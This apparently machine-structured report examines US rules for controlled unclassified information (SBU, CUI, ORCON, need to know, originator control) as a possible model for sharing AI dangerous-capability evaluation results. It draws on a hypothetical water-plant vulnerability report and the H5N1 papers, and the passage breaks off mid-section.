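# Sharing dangerous-capability evaluation results under originator control: how far the US rules for Sensitive But Unclassified information fit

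## Sensitive But Unclassified information, originator control and need to know

Developers of advanced AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. When an evaluation finds such an ability, people outside the company have good reasons to want the details. Government testers want to check the finding, and other developers want to know because their own models may well have the same ability. An outside evaluator is a non-government body, independent of the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests; an auditor is one kind. Outside evaluators cannot judge the work from a press release alone. But publishing everything is also a bad option, because the public includes the few people who would use the details to cause harm.

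The harm from a leak depends on which part of the evaluation result gets out. The result includes the scores, the testers' interpretation of them, transcripts of what the model wrote, the methods, and any weaknesses the testers discovered. An attacker would learn very little from knowing that a model scored 70 per cent on a set of questions about growing viruses, but could learn more from a transcript in which the model corrects a failed laboratory procedure. A full account of the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and further training that the testers used to bring out the model's full ability, would also be more useful than a score, since anyone with a similar model could try the same thing. Risks like these, which arise from the spread of true information, are called information hazards.

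So the developer needs a way to share the details with some people and keep some control over who receives them next. US agencies have long done something close to this with sensitive documents that are not classified. Their older label for such documents is Sensitive But Unclassified (SBU). SBU is easy to confuse with Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), the government-wide system that replaces it, and with ORCON, a marking for classified intelligence.

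### Need to know and the originator's consent

In *Designation and Sharing of Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2008), President George W. Bush defined Sensitive But Unclassified (SBU) as a collective name for the designations agencies had put on documents that warranted some protection from disclosure but not classification. The State Department marked its papers "SBU", the Department of Homeland Security used "For Official Use Only", and other offices used "Law Enforcement Sensitive" or "Limited Official Use".

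The originator of a document is the person or body that produced it and first set the limits on its use. A holder is anyone who legitimately has it, whether or not they produced it. Onward sharing happens when a recipient passes information to someone the sender did not send it to, and two quite different rules can restrict it.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Safeguarding Sensitive But Unclassified (For Official Use Only) Information* (2004) defined need to know as a holder's finding that a prospective recipient required specific information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. The recipient did not need a security clearance, and a holder who was unsure could ask a supervisor or the originator. Under the State Department's *Access to and Use of Information* (2007), the office responsible for the information instead decided which employees needed it. Neither an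 official position nor a clearance was enough by itself to entitle anyone to it.

The other rule is originator control, under which a recipient may not pass information on without the originator's consent. At Homeland Security, an originator who thought a document sensitive enough could add a warning against distributing it beyond the original addressees without the originator's authorisation, and holders had to comply. Without such a warning, a holder could generally share the document for official work if the recipient had a need to know.

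A person can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a developer sends a report on its model's biology results to Ana, who tests models at a government institute, and Ana agrees not to share it without the developer's consent. Ben, at the health department, is drafting rules on which DNA orders suppliers should screen, and needs the report's third chapter to do this properly. Ben has a need to know, but Ana may not forward the chapter until the developer agrees. Suppose instead that the developer had agreed in advance to let anyone at the institute read the report. That consent would cover Carl, who works in the institute's payroll office, but Ana should still refuse to share the report with Carl because Carl's job doesn't require it.

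### Classified information and ORCON

Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret to prevent damage to national security. Sensitive But Unclassified (SBU) information does not meet that standard. The Defense Department acknowledged in an older appendix on *Controlled Unclassified Information* that staff could easily confuse the two, since both often appear in the same document.

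The legal consequences differ a good deal, because the SBU label itself added no criminal penalty. In 2009 Representative Frank Wolf put two State Department cables marked SBU into the Congressional Record. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) observed that this might annoy the department and breach unofficial norms, but that it broke no law. The episode is limited evidence, because the Constitution protects members of Congress for what they say on the floor, whatever the marking. The agencies' own statements are better evidence. The State Department's *Telecommunications Handbook* (2004) calls SBU an "administrative control designation", and Homeland Security warned its staff of administrative or disciplinary action for improper disclosure. Statutes also protected some information in the SBU family, such as tax returns.

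ORCON, short for "originator controlled", is the strict version of originator control and applies to classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Application of Dissemination Controls* lets the originator know and control where a document goes beyond its first distribution, and requires advance permission for further dissemination. The two tests from Ana's case are separate steps here. A recipient who wants to share the document must explain the new reader's mission need, and the originator then weighs the benefits of providing the content against the risks. But a recipient may share an ORCON document within its own organisation without asking, and an agency that is refused permission can ultimately appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

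Officials may not apply ORCON, the originator-control marking, to unclassified information. A developer therefore cannot use it for an unclassified evaluation report, even if everyone agrees the contents are dangerous. The developer could only write similar restrictions into a contract.

Under the former "third agency rule", an agency that received another agency's classified information needed the originating agency's approval before passing it to a third agency. The State Department explains in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sharing other-agency classified information* that a receiving agency may share newer documents with other agencies and US entities that meet the access criteria, unless the originating agency has marked the material as requiring its prior approval.

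### From SBU to CUI

The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that agencies were using the SBU label before the attacks of September 2001 and that no statute defined it. Homeland Security acknowledged in its 2004 directive that, apart from certain types of information protected by statute, the government had no standard criteria for what counted as sensitive, and each agency used its own discretion. The department let any employee or contractor apply the For Official Use Only label to information on a long list, which included reports disclosing security vulnerabilities and technology whose release could help an adversary get round "a process or system". An AI evaluation report written inside the department would easily have qualified.

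In December 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* (2006), the president instructed agencies to standardise. The job was large. By the count in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), the executive branch had more than 100 different markings for such information before the reform of 2010. (The office is the part of the National Archives that oversees the system.)

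President Bush's memorandum of May 2008, the first serious attempt to standardize how agencies handled SBU information, replaced that term with Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). It set up three standard combinations of safeguarding and sharing rules, which agencies had five years to adopt. The framework applied only to terrorism-related information that agencies shared with one another. It weakened originator control by barring originators from imposing additional requirements on recipients, although the originating agency still decided on any sharing beyond the standard instructions.

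The five years were cut short. President Barack Obama ordered a review in May 2009, and according to the National Archives' *Chronology*, the task force made 40 recommendations that December, including a single framework for all SBU information, whether or not it concerned terrorism. Obama adopted this wider scope in Executive Order 13556 of 4 November 2010, which also rescinded the 2008 memorandum. The order, published in the Federal Register as *EO 13556* (2010), made CUI categories the exclusive designations for unclassified information that needs protection. It also required agencies to leave information undesignated if there was significant doubt about whether to designate it.

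The Information Security Oversight Office published detailed rules six years later, on 14 September 2016, and they took effect two months after that. The rules, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) in the Code of Federal Regulations, are still in force, and three of the changes they made matter for anyone who wants to borrow from the system.

Sensitivity alone was no longer enough to restrict a document. Information is CUI only if it meets two conditions. The government must create or possess it, or someone else must do so for the government. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit agencies to control it. An agency head's general authority to run the agency does not satisfy this second condition.

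The test for recipients also changed. Instead of applying need to know, a holder must reasonably expect the recipient to have a "lawful Government purpose", meaning any activity that the US government authorises or recognises as within its own legal authorities or those of outside bodies such as state police. As written, this test is looser. Homeland Security's holders had to find that a recipient required the specific information, whereas under the CUI rules access need only further the purpose, unless another restriction applies. The Oversight Office declined to say who in general may be an authorised holder, explaining that no "simple, universal rules" exist, and left agencies to decide within the law.

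Finally, the originator lost its central role. The designating agency, which is the executive-branch agency that designates the information as CUI or approves the designation, now decides whether to narrow a document's circulation. It may do so only with a limited dissemination control, an approved marking that restricts who may receive the document, for instance to a list of named recipients. A recipient that wants tighter limits has to ask the designating agency. That agency also has the main say over decontrol, the formal removal of handling restrictions. The distinction between originator and designating agency often makes no difference because the agency wrote the document itself, but it matters a great deal when a private company wrote the document and an agency only received it.

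| | SBU | CUI | ORCON |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Unclassified information that an agency treated as sensitive | Unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to control | Classified intelligence |
| Who may receive it | People with a need to know | People with a lawful government purpose, subject to any limits on the document | Those on the distribution list and their own organisations; others with a mission need and the originator's permission |
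| Who may limit onward sharing | The originator, where agency rules allowed it | The designating agency, with approved controls | The originator |

The latest step came on 2 September 2026, when the office issued *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026). The notice reminded all federal agencies that the 2010 order requires them to have a CUI programme, and listed what each programme must contain, from a senior official in charge to procedures for challenging a designation. It also withdrew a 2020 notice on implementation deadlines. The guidance binds agencies, but applies to private parties only through a contract or other legal authority.

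### Where the old labels survive

Some organizations were still replacing older markings with Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) in 2026. The Coast Guard began replacing For Official Use Only and SBU on new documents only in July 2026, almost ten years after the CUI regulation took effect. Its staff need not re-mark old files that remain under Coast Guard control (Barido, 2026, *Coast Guard adopts 'CUI' framework to better protect sensitive information*). UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, planned to move from "Official Use Only" to CUI on 1 September 2026.

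The State Department still uses SBU as a working term. Its *Security Incident Program* (2025) counts accidentally leaving an SBU document in an airport as an infraction, and knowingly throwing one away unshredded as a more serious violation. The department's network rules (2026) also use the term. The current version of *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), a chapter of the department's staff manual, dates from 2 September 2026, the same day as the Oversight Office's notice. It lists "sensitive but unclassified" and "controlled unclassified information" separately in its definition of protected information, and its list of authorities still includes a manual chapter titled "Sensitive But Unclassified Information".

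Under the CUI regulation, the old markings are void and no longer indicate that information is protected or qualifies as CUI. The information itself may still qualify, in which case a holder must protect it regardless of how it is marked. An SBU marking on a State Department paper is therefore a fair guide to how the department's staff will treat it, but does not establish its status under the government-wide rules.

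The old SBU practice is more relevant to AI evaluation results than the old label. Here, "the SBU model" means sharing an unclassified document with people who need it for their work, while its originator can restrict onward sharing. The current legal form of this practice is CUI, which is an imperfect fit because it gives the originator less power than some older agency rules did. A developer also cannot simply adopt CUI, because the Oversight Office stated in 2016 that information a private body generates for itself, and does not create, collect or possess for the federal government, is not CUI.

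## How a controlled document is marked, shared and passed on

Suppose Ruth, an engineer at the Department of Homeland Security, inspects a town's water plant and finds that anyone on the internet can control the pumps that add chlorine. She writes a ten-page report that names the plant, lists the commands that worked and recommends a repair. Other towns use the same pump controller, so their officials have good reason to read the report, but it would also help someone who wanted to poison a town's water.

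Under Homeland Security's 2004 directive on Sensitive But Unclassified (SBU) information, whoever held the report decided who else needed to know. Ruth had originator control only if the report carried a warning against distribution beyond the original addressees. Under the Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) regulation, holders should share the report for any lawful government purpose unless an approved limit applies, and Ruth's agency decides whether to impose one.

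### Marking the report

Under the Department of Homeland Security's directive, Ruth could mark the report For Official Use Only without asking anyone, because reports of security vulnerabilities were on the department's list of sensitive information. Only supervisors and managers could designate information that was not on the list. The words went on the covers, the title page and every page with sensitive content. The report did not have to name its originator, even though a holder who was unsure whether a new reader should see it was supposed to ask either a supervisor or the originator. It did not need an end date either, and the designation lasted until Ruth or a responsible manager removed it.

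The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote to the department about this after the directive was revised in January 2005. According to POGO's *DHS Closes the Door on Accessing FOIA-able Information* (2005), employees, contractors and consultants could all restrict information indefinitely without review or appeal. The complaint also fits the 2004 text, which let managers remove a label but gave readers no procedure for contesting one.

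Marking takes more work under the CUI regulation, because Ruth must find a category that covers the report. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for water assessments covers vulnerability assessments of public drinking water systems and gives "CUI//WATER" as a possible page heading. The first page must also identify the designating agency, so a later reader at least knows whom to ask. Under the regulation, the agency includes, where feasible, a date or event that will end the controls. The Information Security Oversight Office's September 2026 notice requires a date or event for all CUI, without that qualification.

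The water category also shows how much CUI depends on other laws. The entry cites one paragraph of the federal drinking-water statute as the authority for control and the next paragraph for penalties. But Congress rewrote that section in 2018. In the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the first paragraph now covers only state and local demands for a utility's assessment, and the second no longer exists. The old protections continue for assessments that utilities had already sent to the Environmental Protection Agency. A utility now only has to certify that it has done an assessment, and it keeps the assessment itself. A careful lawyer at Ruth's department would therefore want a different legal basis before anyone marked a new report. In the rest of the example, the lawyer has found one.

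Suppose that Homeland Security had inspected the same pumps two years earlier and noticed nothing. Neither set of rules allows anyone to restrict the report because this is embarrassing. The 2004 ban covered illegality, negligence, ineptitude and other disreputable circumstances that would embarrass a government agency. The CUI ban also covers embarrassment to any person or to the government's partners, so the department may not use a marking to spare the plant's operator embarrassment. The ban is hard to enforce when the embarrassing fact is in the same paragraph as a dangerous one. Ruth can reduce the problem by marking each portion of the report separately. The CUI regulation encourages this, but the 2004 directive did not require it in a document like this.

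### Sending it to another official

Ruth sends the report to Omar, who works on water safety at the Environmental Protection Agency. Lena, a state regulator, oversees forty plants, several of which have the same controller. She asks Omar for a copy.

If the report carried no extra warning, the 2004 directive let Omar decide whether to share it. Lena had to require the information for official duties, and the sharing had to further a coordinated official activity. Omar did not have to consult Ruth beforehand or tell Ruth afterwards. If an official at another agency asked Homeland Security for a document and there was no coordinated activity, that agency had to apply in writing, naming the intended readers and explaining why they needed the information. The Homeland Security office that ran the programme then decided.

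If Ruth had added the warning about original addressees, Omar would have had to ask her first, however obvious Lena's need was. The directive set no deadline for Ruth's answer and no way to appeal a refusal. Ruth also didn't need a manager's approval to add the warning. This gave an ordinary employee real power, but only if they thought to add the warning before sending the report.

An official could also post a document on the department's intranet after deciding that everyone with access to that site needed to know its contents. POGO objected that employees with no such need could then read it. The department relied on the judgement of the person posting the document, so one mistake could expose a report to everyone with access to the site.

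Omar faces a different question under the CUI rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. Omar should share the report if four things are true:

- Sharing it furthers a lawful government purpose.
- Sharing it complies with the law or policy that made the information CUI.
- No approved limit on circulation rules Lena out.
- No other law forbids it.

Supervising water plants is within a state regulator's legal authority, so Lena passes the first test. Omar must also reasonably expect her to have a basic understanding of how to handle CUI. Holders should "disseminate and encourage access to" ordinary CUI. Some categories have stricter rules in their own statutes, and those rules take priority. Otherwise Ruth, who wrote the report, has no say in whether Omar shares it with Lena.

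### The limits that an agency may add

The National Archives' *CUI Registry* lists the approved limited dissemination controls, several of which limit readers by employer. If Homeland Security marks the report FED ONLY, Omar may read it, but Lena may not because she works for a state. FEDCON also allows federal contractors who need the report for their contract work, but still not Lena. NOCON excludes federal contractors but allows state, local and tribal employees.

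NOFORN excludes foreign governments, foreign organisations and anyone who is not a US citizen. In Ruth's case, if a Dutch company makes the controller, NOFORN would prevent the department from showing the report to the people best placed to repair the controller. DISPLAY ONLY is milder. It lets the department show the information to officials in a named country without giving them a copy to keep in any medium. The registry has no equivalent for American readers, although one would appeal to anyone worried about stray copies.

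DL ONLY, short for "dissemination list controlled", is the closest marking to Ruth's old warning. Only the people, organisations or other bodies on an accompanying list may receive the document. According to *CUI Quick Marking Tips*, a guide on the University of Texas at El Paso's website, the list must be on the document, attached to it or available through a link on it. DL ONLY replaces other limited dissemination controls on the same document, but does not override a law, federal regulation or government-wide policy that requires sharing. How tightly it restricts sharing depends on how the agency writes the list. The agency can limit a report to Omar and Lena by naming only them, while naming the Environmental Protection Agency might let many people have it.

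The designating agency's policy determines which employees may apply these markings and when, so Ruth cannot add one to the report at her own discretion. Omar would need that agency's permission to add one. An official who has consulted the policy and still has significant doubt about whether a limit is appropriate should leave it off.

The regulation also forbids agencies to write handling restrictions into an agreement beyond those that the CUI rules permit. Homeland Security therefore cannot use a contract to restore the wording of the 2004 warning. It has to choose a limit from the registry or rely on a statute that sets special rules for the category.

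### How ORCON goes further

DL ONLY controls who may have a document. ORCON, the originator-control marking for classified intelligence, also restricts what recipients do with it.

Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a hacking group knows about the pumps, and sends a classified ORCON report to a second agency. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's policy lets the second agency use the contents in its own analysis, as long as the analysis goes only to people the rules already allow to see the original. But the second agency needs the originator's permission before it takes investigative, operational or legal action based on the report, such as raiding the hackers' office.

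Under DL ONLY, Omar could use Ruth's report for any lawful government purpose without asking Homeland Security. If Omar's agency has the power to order the plant to disconnect its pumps, it could cite the report in the order.

A request to share an ORCON report more widely must identify every proposed recipient agency and every proposed use. The originator has three days to review it, or generally up to seven if it gives the requester a reason for the delay. For an urgent matter, such as an arrest or a military operation, the limit is 24 hours. If someone needs an answer in under eight hours because of an imminent threat to life or to the country, emergency disclosure rules apply instead. An originator that refuses must give written reasons. Originators can avoid some of these requests by approving likely readers in advance.

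Asking permission each time causes delay, which troubled officials early on. The CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* (1975), a set of internal papers, includes a complaint from the Defense Intelligence Agency that one of its warnings about Syria had reached the American commander in Europe 12 hours late. The warning was delayed because officials disagreed about what ORCON meant and someone then had to remove the sensitive parts. The Defense Intelligence Agency wanted the CIA's operations centre to be able to release such material on request. The CIA directorate that produced the intelligence refused to give blanket permission and pointed to its existing clearance office, which had an after-hours line. But it agreed that a commander who had received the original cable could also receive an analysis of it without a new request,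 as long as the same controls applied.

The CUI regulation gives recipients no comparable timetable. If Lena is missing from a DL ONLY list, Omar can ask Homeland Security to add her, but no rule sets a deadline for the reply or requires written reasons. A dispute can go to the Information Security Oversight Office, but that process is slow for adding one name.

### Tear lines, copies and paraphrases

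An originator can avoid many requests by also writing a version that more people may read. Intelligence agencies do this with a tear line. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Security Controls on the Dissemination of Intelligence Information* (1998) defined it as the place in a report, usually a row of dashes, where a sanitised version begins. This version should give the substance of the report without identifying the sensitive sources and methods. Current ORCON policy requires originators to use a tear line or a similar technique.

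Ruth could use a tear line, putting the plant's name and the commands that worked above it. Below it, Ruth could write that this model of controller accepts remote commands without a password and that operators should disconnect it from the internet. Lena could act on the lower part alone. The method works less well when the advice reveals the secret, as it partly does here, since an attacker who reads the lower part learns which controller to look for. The CUI regulation does not require a tear line, although portion marks help a holder pick out the parts that need no control.

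Holders of CUI may copy it to further a lawful government purpose, without asking the designating agency. They must make sure that the printer or scanner does not retain the data, or clean it afterwards. They may also re-use the information, which the regulation defines as incorporating, restating or paraphrasing it in a new document. The handling rules cover re-use, so they still apply if Omar puts Ruth's findings in a new email. The definition of a document is also broad, and includes drafts, notes, file metadata and even conversations.

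The 2004 directive had no separate rule on copying or paraphrase, but it forbade holders to pass sensitive information "orally, visually, or electronically" to unauthorised people. That would cover Omar describing the flaw over lunch.

Originators of ORCON material once had more control over its reuse. The definition in the CIA papers barred recipients from extracting information and putting it in other reports without the originator's permission. By 1998, recipients could include ORCON information in their own briefings and reports as long as no one but the original recipients would see them. The current policy takes the same approach.

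In all these systems, a rewritten sentence remains under control if it conveys the controlled information, but people may not notice it. The marking on Ruth's report is easy to see, but an email in which Omar puts two of the report's sentences in his own words looks like any other email.

### Companies and other private recipients

The company that runs the plant needs the report more than anyone, and it is outside the government. In 2004 Homeland Security required its employees and contractors to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a programme manager could ask other recipients to sign one too. OMB Watch's *DHS Cancels Nondisclosure Agreements for Unclassified Information* (2005) recounts that the department even began asking congressional aides to sign, then backed down under pressure from congressional offices, unions and the press. It may have backed down only partly, since according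 to POGO the revised policy exempted employees but still required contractors and consultants to sign and to accept inspections "at any time or place".

Under CUI, an agency should make a formal agreement with a private recipient whenever feasible. At a minimum, the recipient must agree to:

- handle the information under the CUI order, regulation and registry;
- accept that misuse carries whatever penalties the applicable laws and policies provide;
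- report any failure to follow the handling rules to the agency that supplied the information.

If that agency is not the designating agency, it must notify the agency that is. When an agency sets security requirements for ordinary CUI on a private company's own computers, it must use NIST SP 800-171, a published federal security standard. It may not treat those computers as its own.

The rules for federal contractors are more detailed. The Information Security Oversight Office's 2026 notice requires agencies to tell a main contractor which government-supplied information is CUI, how to recognise CUI that the contractor produces, how to challenge a designation, and what the penalties are. Government-wide contract rules were close to completion in October 2026. According to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026), they will require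 contractors to report cyber breaches within 72 hours.

An agency is in a much weaker position when it cannot get an agreement. Suppose the plant's operator refuses to sign anything but has to learn about the pumps before someone attacks them. Homeland Security may share the report if its mission requires it to. It must then tell the operator that the government strongly encourages CUI protections, and that these should accompany the information if the operator passes it on. Because this is only a request, an operator that forwards the report to an equipment dealer has broken no promise. Unless some other law applies, the department can do little except consider more carefully whether to send another report.

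None of this would apply if the operator's own engineers had found the flaw and written it up for the company, because their memo would not be CUI.

### Readers the originator cannot keep out

The CUI regulation lists several recipients with whom an agency may share information without a written agreement:

- Congress, including its committees and offices;
- courts, and anyone who must receive the information under a court order;
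- the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency;
- people who obtain the information through a request under the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act.

Any right they have to Ruth's report comes from other law, such as a judge's order, not from this exemption, and the CUI marking does not weaken that right. When a law requires or permits an agency to disclose information, officials must apply that law's criteria.

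Members of the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials must decide a request for a report by looking at its contents and the Act's exemptions, and may not refuse merely because the cover says "CUI". In 2004, Homeland Security likewise had to review requests for its restricted documents case by case. An exemption might well protect the pump commands, but Ruth cannot create one by choosing a stronger marking.

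An agency that discloses a report to a single requester may have to keep controlling its own copies, because a response to one person does not automatically count as public release. But the regulation does not seek to cover private recipients who get CUI under disclosure laws, so a journalist who obtains the report this way is not bound by the CUI handling rules.

Whistleblowers can also disclose controlled information. The CUI marking does not determine whether an employee may lawfully disclose it, and does not reduce whistleblowers' legal protections.

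ORCON leaves more control with the originator, even over sharing with Congress. Its policy encourages originators to approve sharing with the congressional oversight committees in advance, and requires them to answer urgent requests made on the committees' behalf within 24 hours.

### Challenges, penalties and the end of control

Suppose Lena thinks the whole report should be public so that every town can check its pumps. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a legitimate holder who believes in good faith that a CUI designation is wrong should notify the agency that supplied the document. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give an expected timetable, let the challenger explain her reasons, and identify the official who will decide. Lena can remain anonymous, and the agency must ensure that nobody retaliates against her. Until the official decides, she should keep following the marking.

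If the agency rejects the challenge, Lena can take the dispute to the Information Security Oversight Office. The final appeal goes through the White House budget office to the President. Ruth's department therefore decides first on its own marking but can be overruled later. The Oversight Office's 2026 notice also requires agencies to send the outcome to all authorised holders, which is sensible because copies already shared may still carry the old marking.

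The 2004 directive had stronger rules for leaks than for challenges to a marking. An employee or contractor who learned of an improper disclosure had to report it to the originator and the local security official by the next working day. The originator could then request an inquiry but did not choose the punishment. On request, a security official or another appointee had to investigate the cause, the effects and whether discipline was appropriate.

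Under CUI, each agency sets its own procedure for investigating misuse. Misuse includes honest mistakes and can include marking information that does not qualify, so Ruth could be at fault for restricting a harmless report as well as for leaking a dangerous one. The regulation creates no general penalty, so agency heads use their existing disciplinary powers over their staff. Some categories also have penalties in their own statutes, though the water category shows why it is worth checking that those penalties still exist.

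Ruth's department should decontrol the report as soon as practicable once the information no longer needs protection. It might set 30 June 2027 as the end date, and from that day holders could treat the report as decontrolled without asking anyone. If the department chose an event instead, any holder would have to be able to verify that the event had happened. "When the plant replaces the controller" would be a poor choice unless the plant announced the work or the report gave a contact who could confirm it. The department can also decontrol the report early, on its own initiative or at a holder's request.

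Even after a report is decontrolled, releasing it to the public requires a separate decision under the agency's rules. If someone posts the report online without authority, it stays controlled. Omar and Lena must go on protecting their copies even though the public can read the report, and the department may not decontrol it to hide the leak.

In the table, the originator under CUI means Ruth's department, because the regulation gives Ruth no personal right to refuse anything.

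| Step | Who decided under the 2004 directive | Who decides under CUI | What the originator can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a limit on readers | The originator | The designating agency, from the approved list | Under CUI, a recipient's request for a tighter limit |
| Sharing with another official | The holder, by need to know | The holder, by lawful government purpose | Nothing, unless the report carries a warning (2004) or an approved limit (CUI) |
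| Admitting a reader outside the limit | The originator | The designating agency | The new reader |
| Copying or paraphrasing | The holder | The holder | Nothing, if the new version goes only to permitted readers |
| Sharing with a company | The holder; a programme manager could ask for a non-disclosure agreement | The holder, with an agreement where feasible | Only readers whom a warning or approved limit excludes |
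| Answering Congress, a court or the Government Accountability Office | No rule in the directive | Officials or judges, under other law | Nothing on the strength of a CUI marking |
| Answering a freedom-of-information request | The agency, under the Act | The agency, under the Act | Nothing on the strength of the marking |
| Deciding a challenge to the marking | No procedure | The agency, then the Oversight Office, then the President | The challenge at first, subject to appeal |
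| Ending the controls | The originator or a responsible manager | The designating agency, or a date it has already set | A request to end them early |

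## How these rules have worked in practice

The rules in Ruth's case work only if Omar knows what the marking on the report means and can find someone to settle any doubt. Under the old Sensitive But Unclassified (SBU) labels, officials often did not know what a marking meant and could not find anyone to settle the question.

### Fifty-six labels

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed 26 federal agencies in 2005 and early 2006 about their labels for sensitive unclassified information. The agencies reported 56 labels, 16 of which belonged to one agency (GAO, *Information Sharing*, 2006). The true number was probably higher, because agencies differed over what counted as a label. For example, only the Environmental Protection Agency listed "Draft", although other agencies may well have stamped their drafts too.

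The same label could mean different things at different agencies. Thirteen agencies used "For Official Use Only", with at least five definitions among them. At the Commerce Department, "Law Enforcement Sensitive" included information about protecting senior officials. At the Office of Personnel Management, it meant information that could expose investigators' sources and methods. The Department of Homeland Security used the phrase without formally defining it.

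Agencies could also mark the same information differently. If a drug-smuggling ring was financing terrorists, customs officers might mark a report on it "For Official Use Only" and keep it in a locked cabinet. The Drug Enforcement Administration might mark the same facts "DEA Sensitive" and require stricter protection. A state police officer who received both reports would have to follow two sets of rules.

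Of the 20 agencies that reported who could apply their labels, 13 had at least one label that any employee could use. At NASA, about 20,000 civil servants and 80,000 contract employees could restrict a document. Of 23 agencies, 12 had no policy on training the people who applied labels, and 18 had no policy on periodically reviewing their decisions. Only the Postal Service and the Agriculture Department set time limits on labels, of five and ten years respectively. Two other agencies sometimes had a label expire after an event, such as the end of trade negotiations. At the rest, a label stayed on until something, such as a freedom-of-information request, made someone look at the document again.

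These figures show that it was easy to over-restrict information, but not how often this happened. GAO asked about policies and did not report how many documents carried unnecessary labels.

The survey also found that 11 of the 26 agencies doubted that others would protect their information, and GAO thought this could lead them to share less. Nine agencies reported no difficulties. There was some reason for doubt, since Homeland Security said that documents it had sent to state and local partners had occasionally appeared on public websites. An Illinois State Police officer, however, complained that at times several agencies sent the same information repeatedly.

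### Restrictions on science

Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should leave fundamental research at universities (basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish) unrestricted, or classify it if national security requires control. The directive provided no category between unrestricted and classified, but SBU labels and similar contract clauses created one.

The Congressional Research Service wrote in its 2006 report on SBU that university associations had found 138 cases in which research awards came with limits on publication or on foreign researchers. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many awards the associations examined, and not all the clauses concerned SBU. In 2002, the presidents of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had objected to the category itself, arguing that vague labels for research would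 stifle scientific creativity and so weaken national security.

The penalties were also inconsistent. J. William Leonard, then head of the Information Security Oversight Office, pointed out that an employee could face criminal charges for leaking Critical Infrastructure Information, a type of unclassified information protected by statute, but might face none for leaking certain classified information. He saw no obvious reason for the difference.

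Withholding research can also reveal information. In the early 1940s the journal *Physical Review* voluntarily held back papers on nuclear fission to avoid helping Germany. Soviet scientists reportedly noticed that American fission papers had stopped appearing, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and began their own inquiries.

### ORCON and the end of the third agency rule

The ORCON marking on classified intelligence had a clearer meaning than most SBU labels, but its users still made mistakes. CIA's *Obtaining Clearance From ORCON and Other Dissemination Controls* (1982) records an April 1982 complaint to the National Intelligence Council, whose analysts used reports from secret sources in broader assessments. The CIA directorate that supplied those reports complained of "occasional failures" to get permission before putting its material into new reports and briefings,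 particularly material marked ORCON.

The Council told its staff to ask for permission early in drafting, and to list every controlled document they had used and the paragraphs where they had used it. They had to ask even if they had absorbed a report into a broader judgement. Omar's paraphrase of Ruth's findings raised the same difficulty, which gets worse with more sources. An analyst who has read 20 reports may write a sentence that depends on three of them and forget which three.

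The memo gives one side's view and doesn't count the failures, so it cannot show how often ORCON failed. But some professionals with security clearances forgot to ask permission, even though they had a procedure for doing so.

The directorate also argued for originator control on the grounds that its sources could go on producing intelligence only if the CIA could protect them from exposure. An informant who expects a report to circulate freely may say less or stop talking. The memo offers no measurements of this effect, though GAO's finding that 11 agencies were worried gives the argument some support. The argument justified a veto over only a narrow class of material. Under the 1981 directive attached to the memo, officials could use ORCON only where a report would readily identify a particularly vulnerable source or method, and neither need to know nor a milder marking would give enough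 protection.

After the attacks of September 2001, critics blamed agencies for withholding too much information. According to GAO, the former vice chair of the commission that investigated the attacks said the government's single greatest failure before them was its failure to share information effectively. The commission wanted to replace need to know with a "need-to-share" culture. Its criticism covered far more than ORCON and does not establish that an ORCON marking kept any particular warning from someone who could have acted on it.

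The third agency rule was an obvious target, because it required the originating agency's consent even when a classified document carried no special marking. Intelligence agencies had already relaxed it among themselves. The 1981 directive let them use one another's intelligence in their own reports unless a marking forbade it, but they still needed permission to pass the original document to a third agency.

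President Obama signed Executive Order 13526 in December 2009, and it took effect in June 2010. It ended the government-wide default of requiring the originator's prior consent for sharing. Documents from before the change stayed under the old rule. Originators can still veto the sharing of newer documents, but only if they mark them in advance. If an originator forgets to mark a document, an agency that receives it can share it with other eligible agencies.

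### The bird-flu papers

The closest scientific precedent for sharing dangerous results selectively began in 2011. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to the American journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, submitted one to the British journal *Nature*. Public health officials could use the findings to watch for similar changes in wild viruses, but someone might also use them to make a virus that could start a pandemic.

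The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. It unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members called this recommendation unprecedented for the life sciences. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and journals, who did not have to follow it.

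#### The channel that nobody had built

The recommendation depended on getting the missing details to the scientists and health officials who could use them. NIH announced on 20 December 2011 that the government was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need, which applied the need-to-know principle to unclassified papers by university scientists.

The editors of both journals would not decide whether to cut the papers until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the removed material, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. John Steinbruner, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, was frustrated that no system for sharing it existed. About five years earlier, he and colleagues had studied a similar scenario and concluded that the government would need one.

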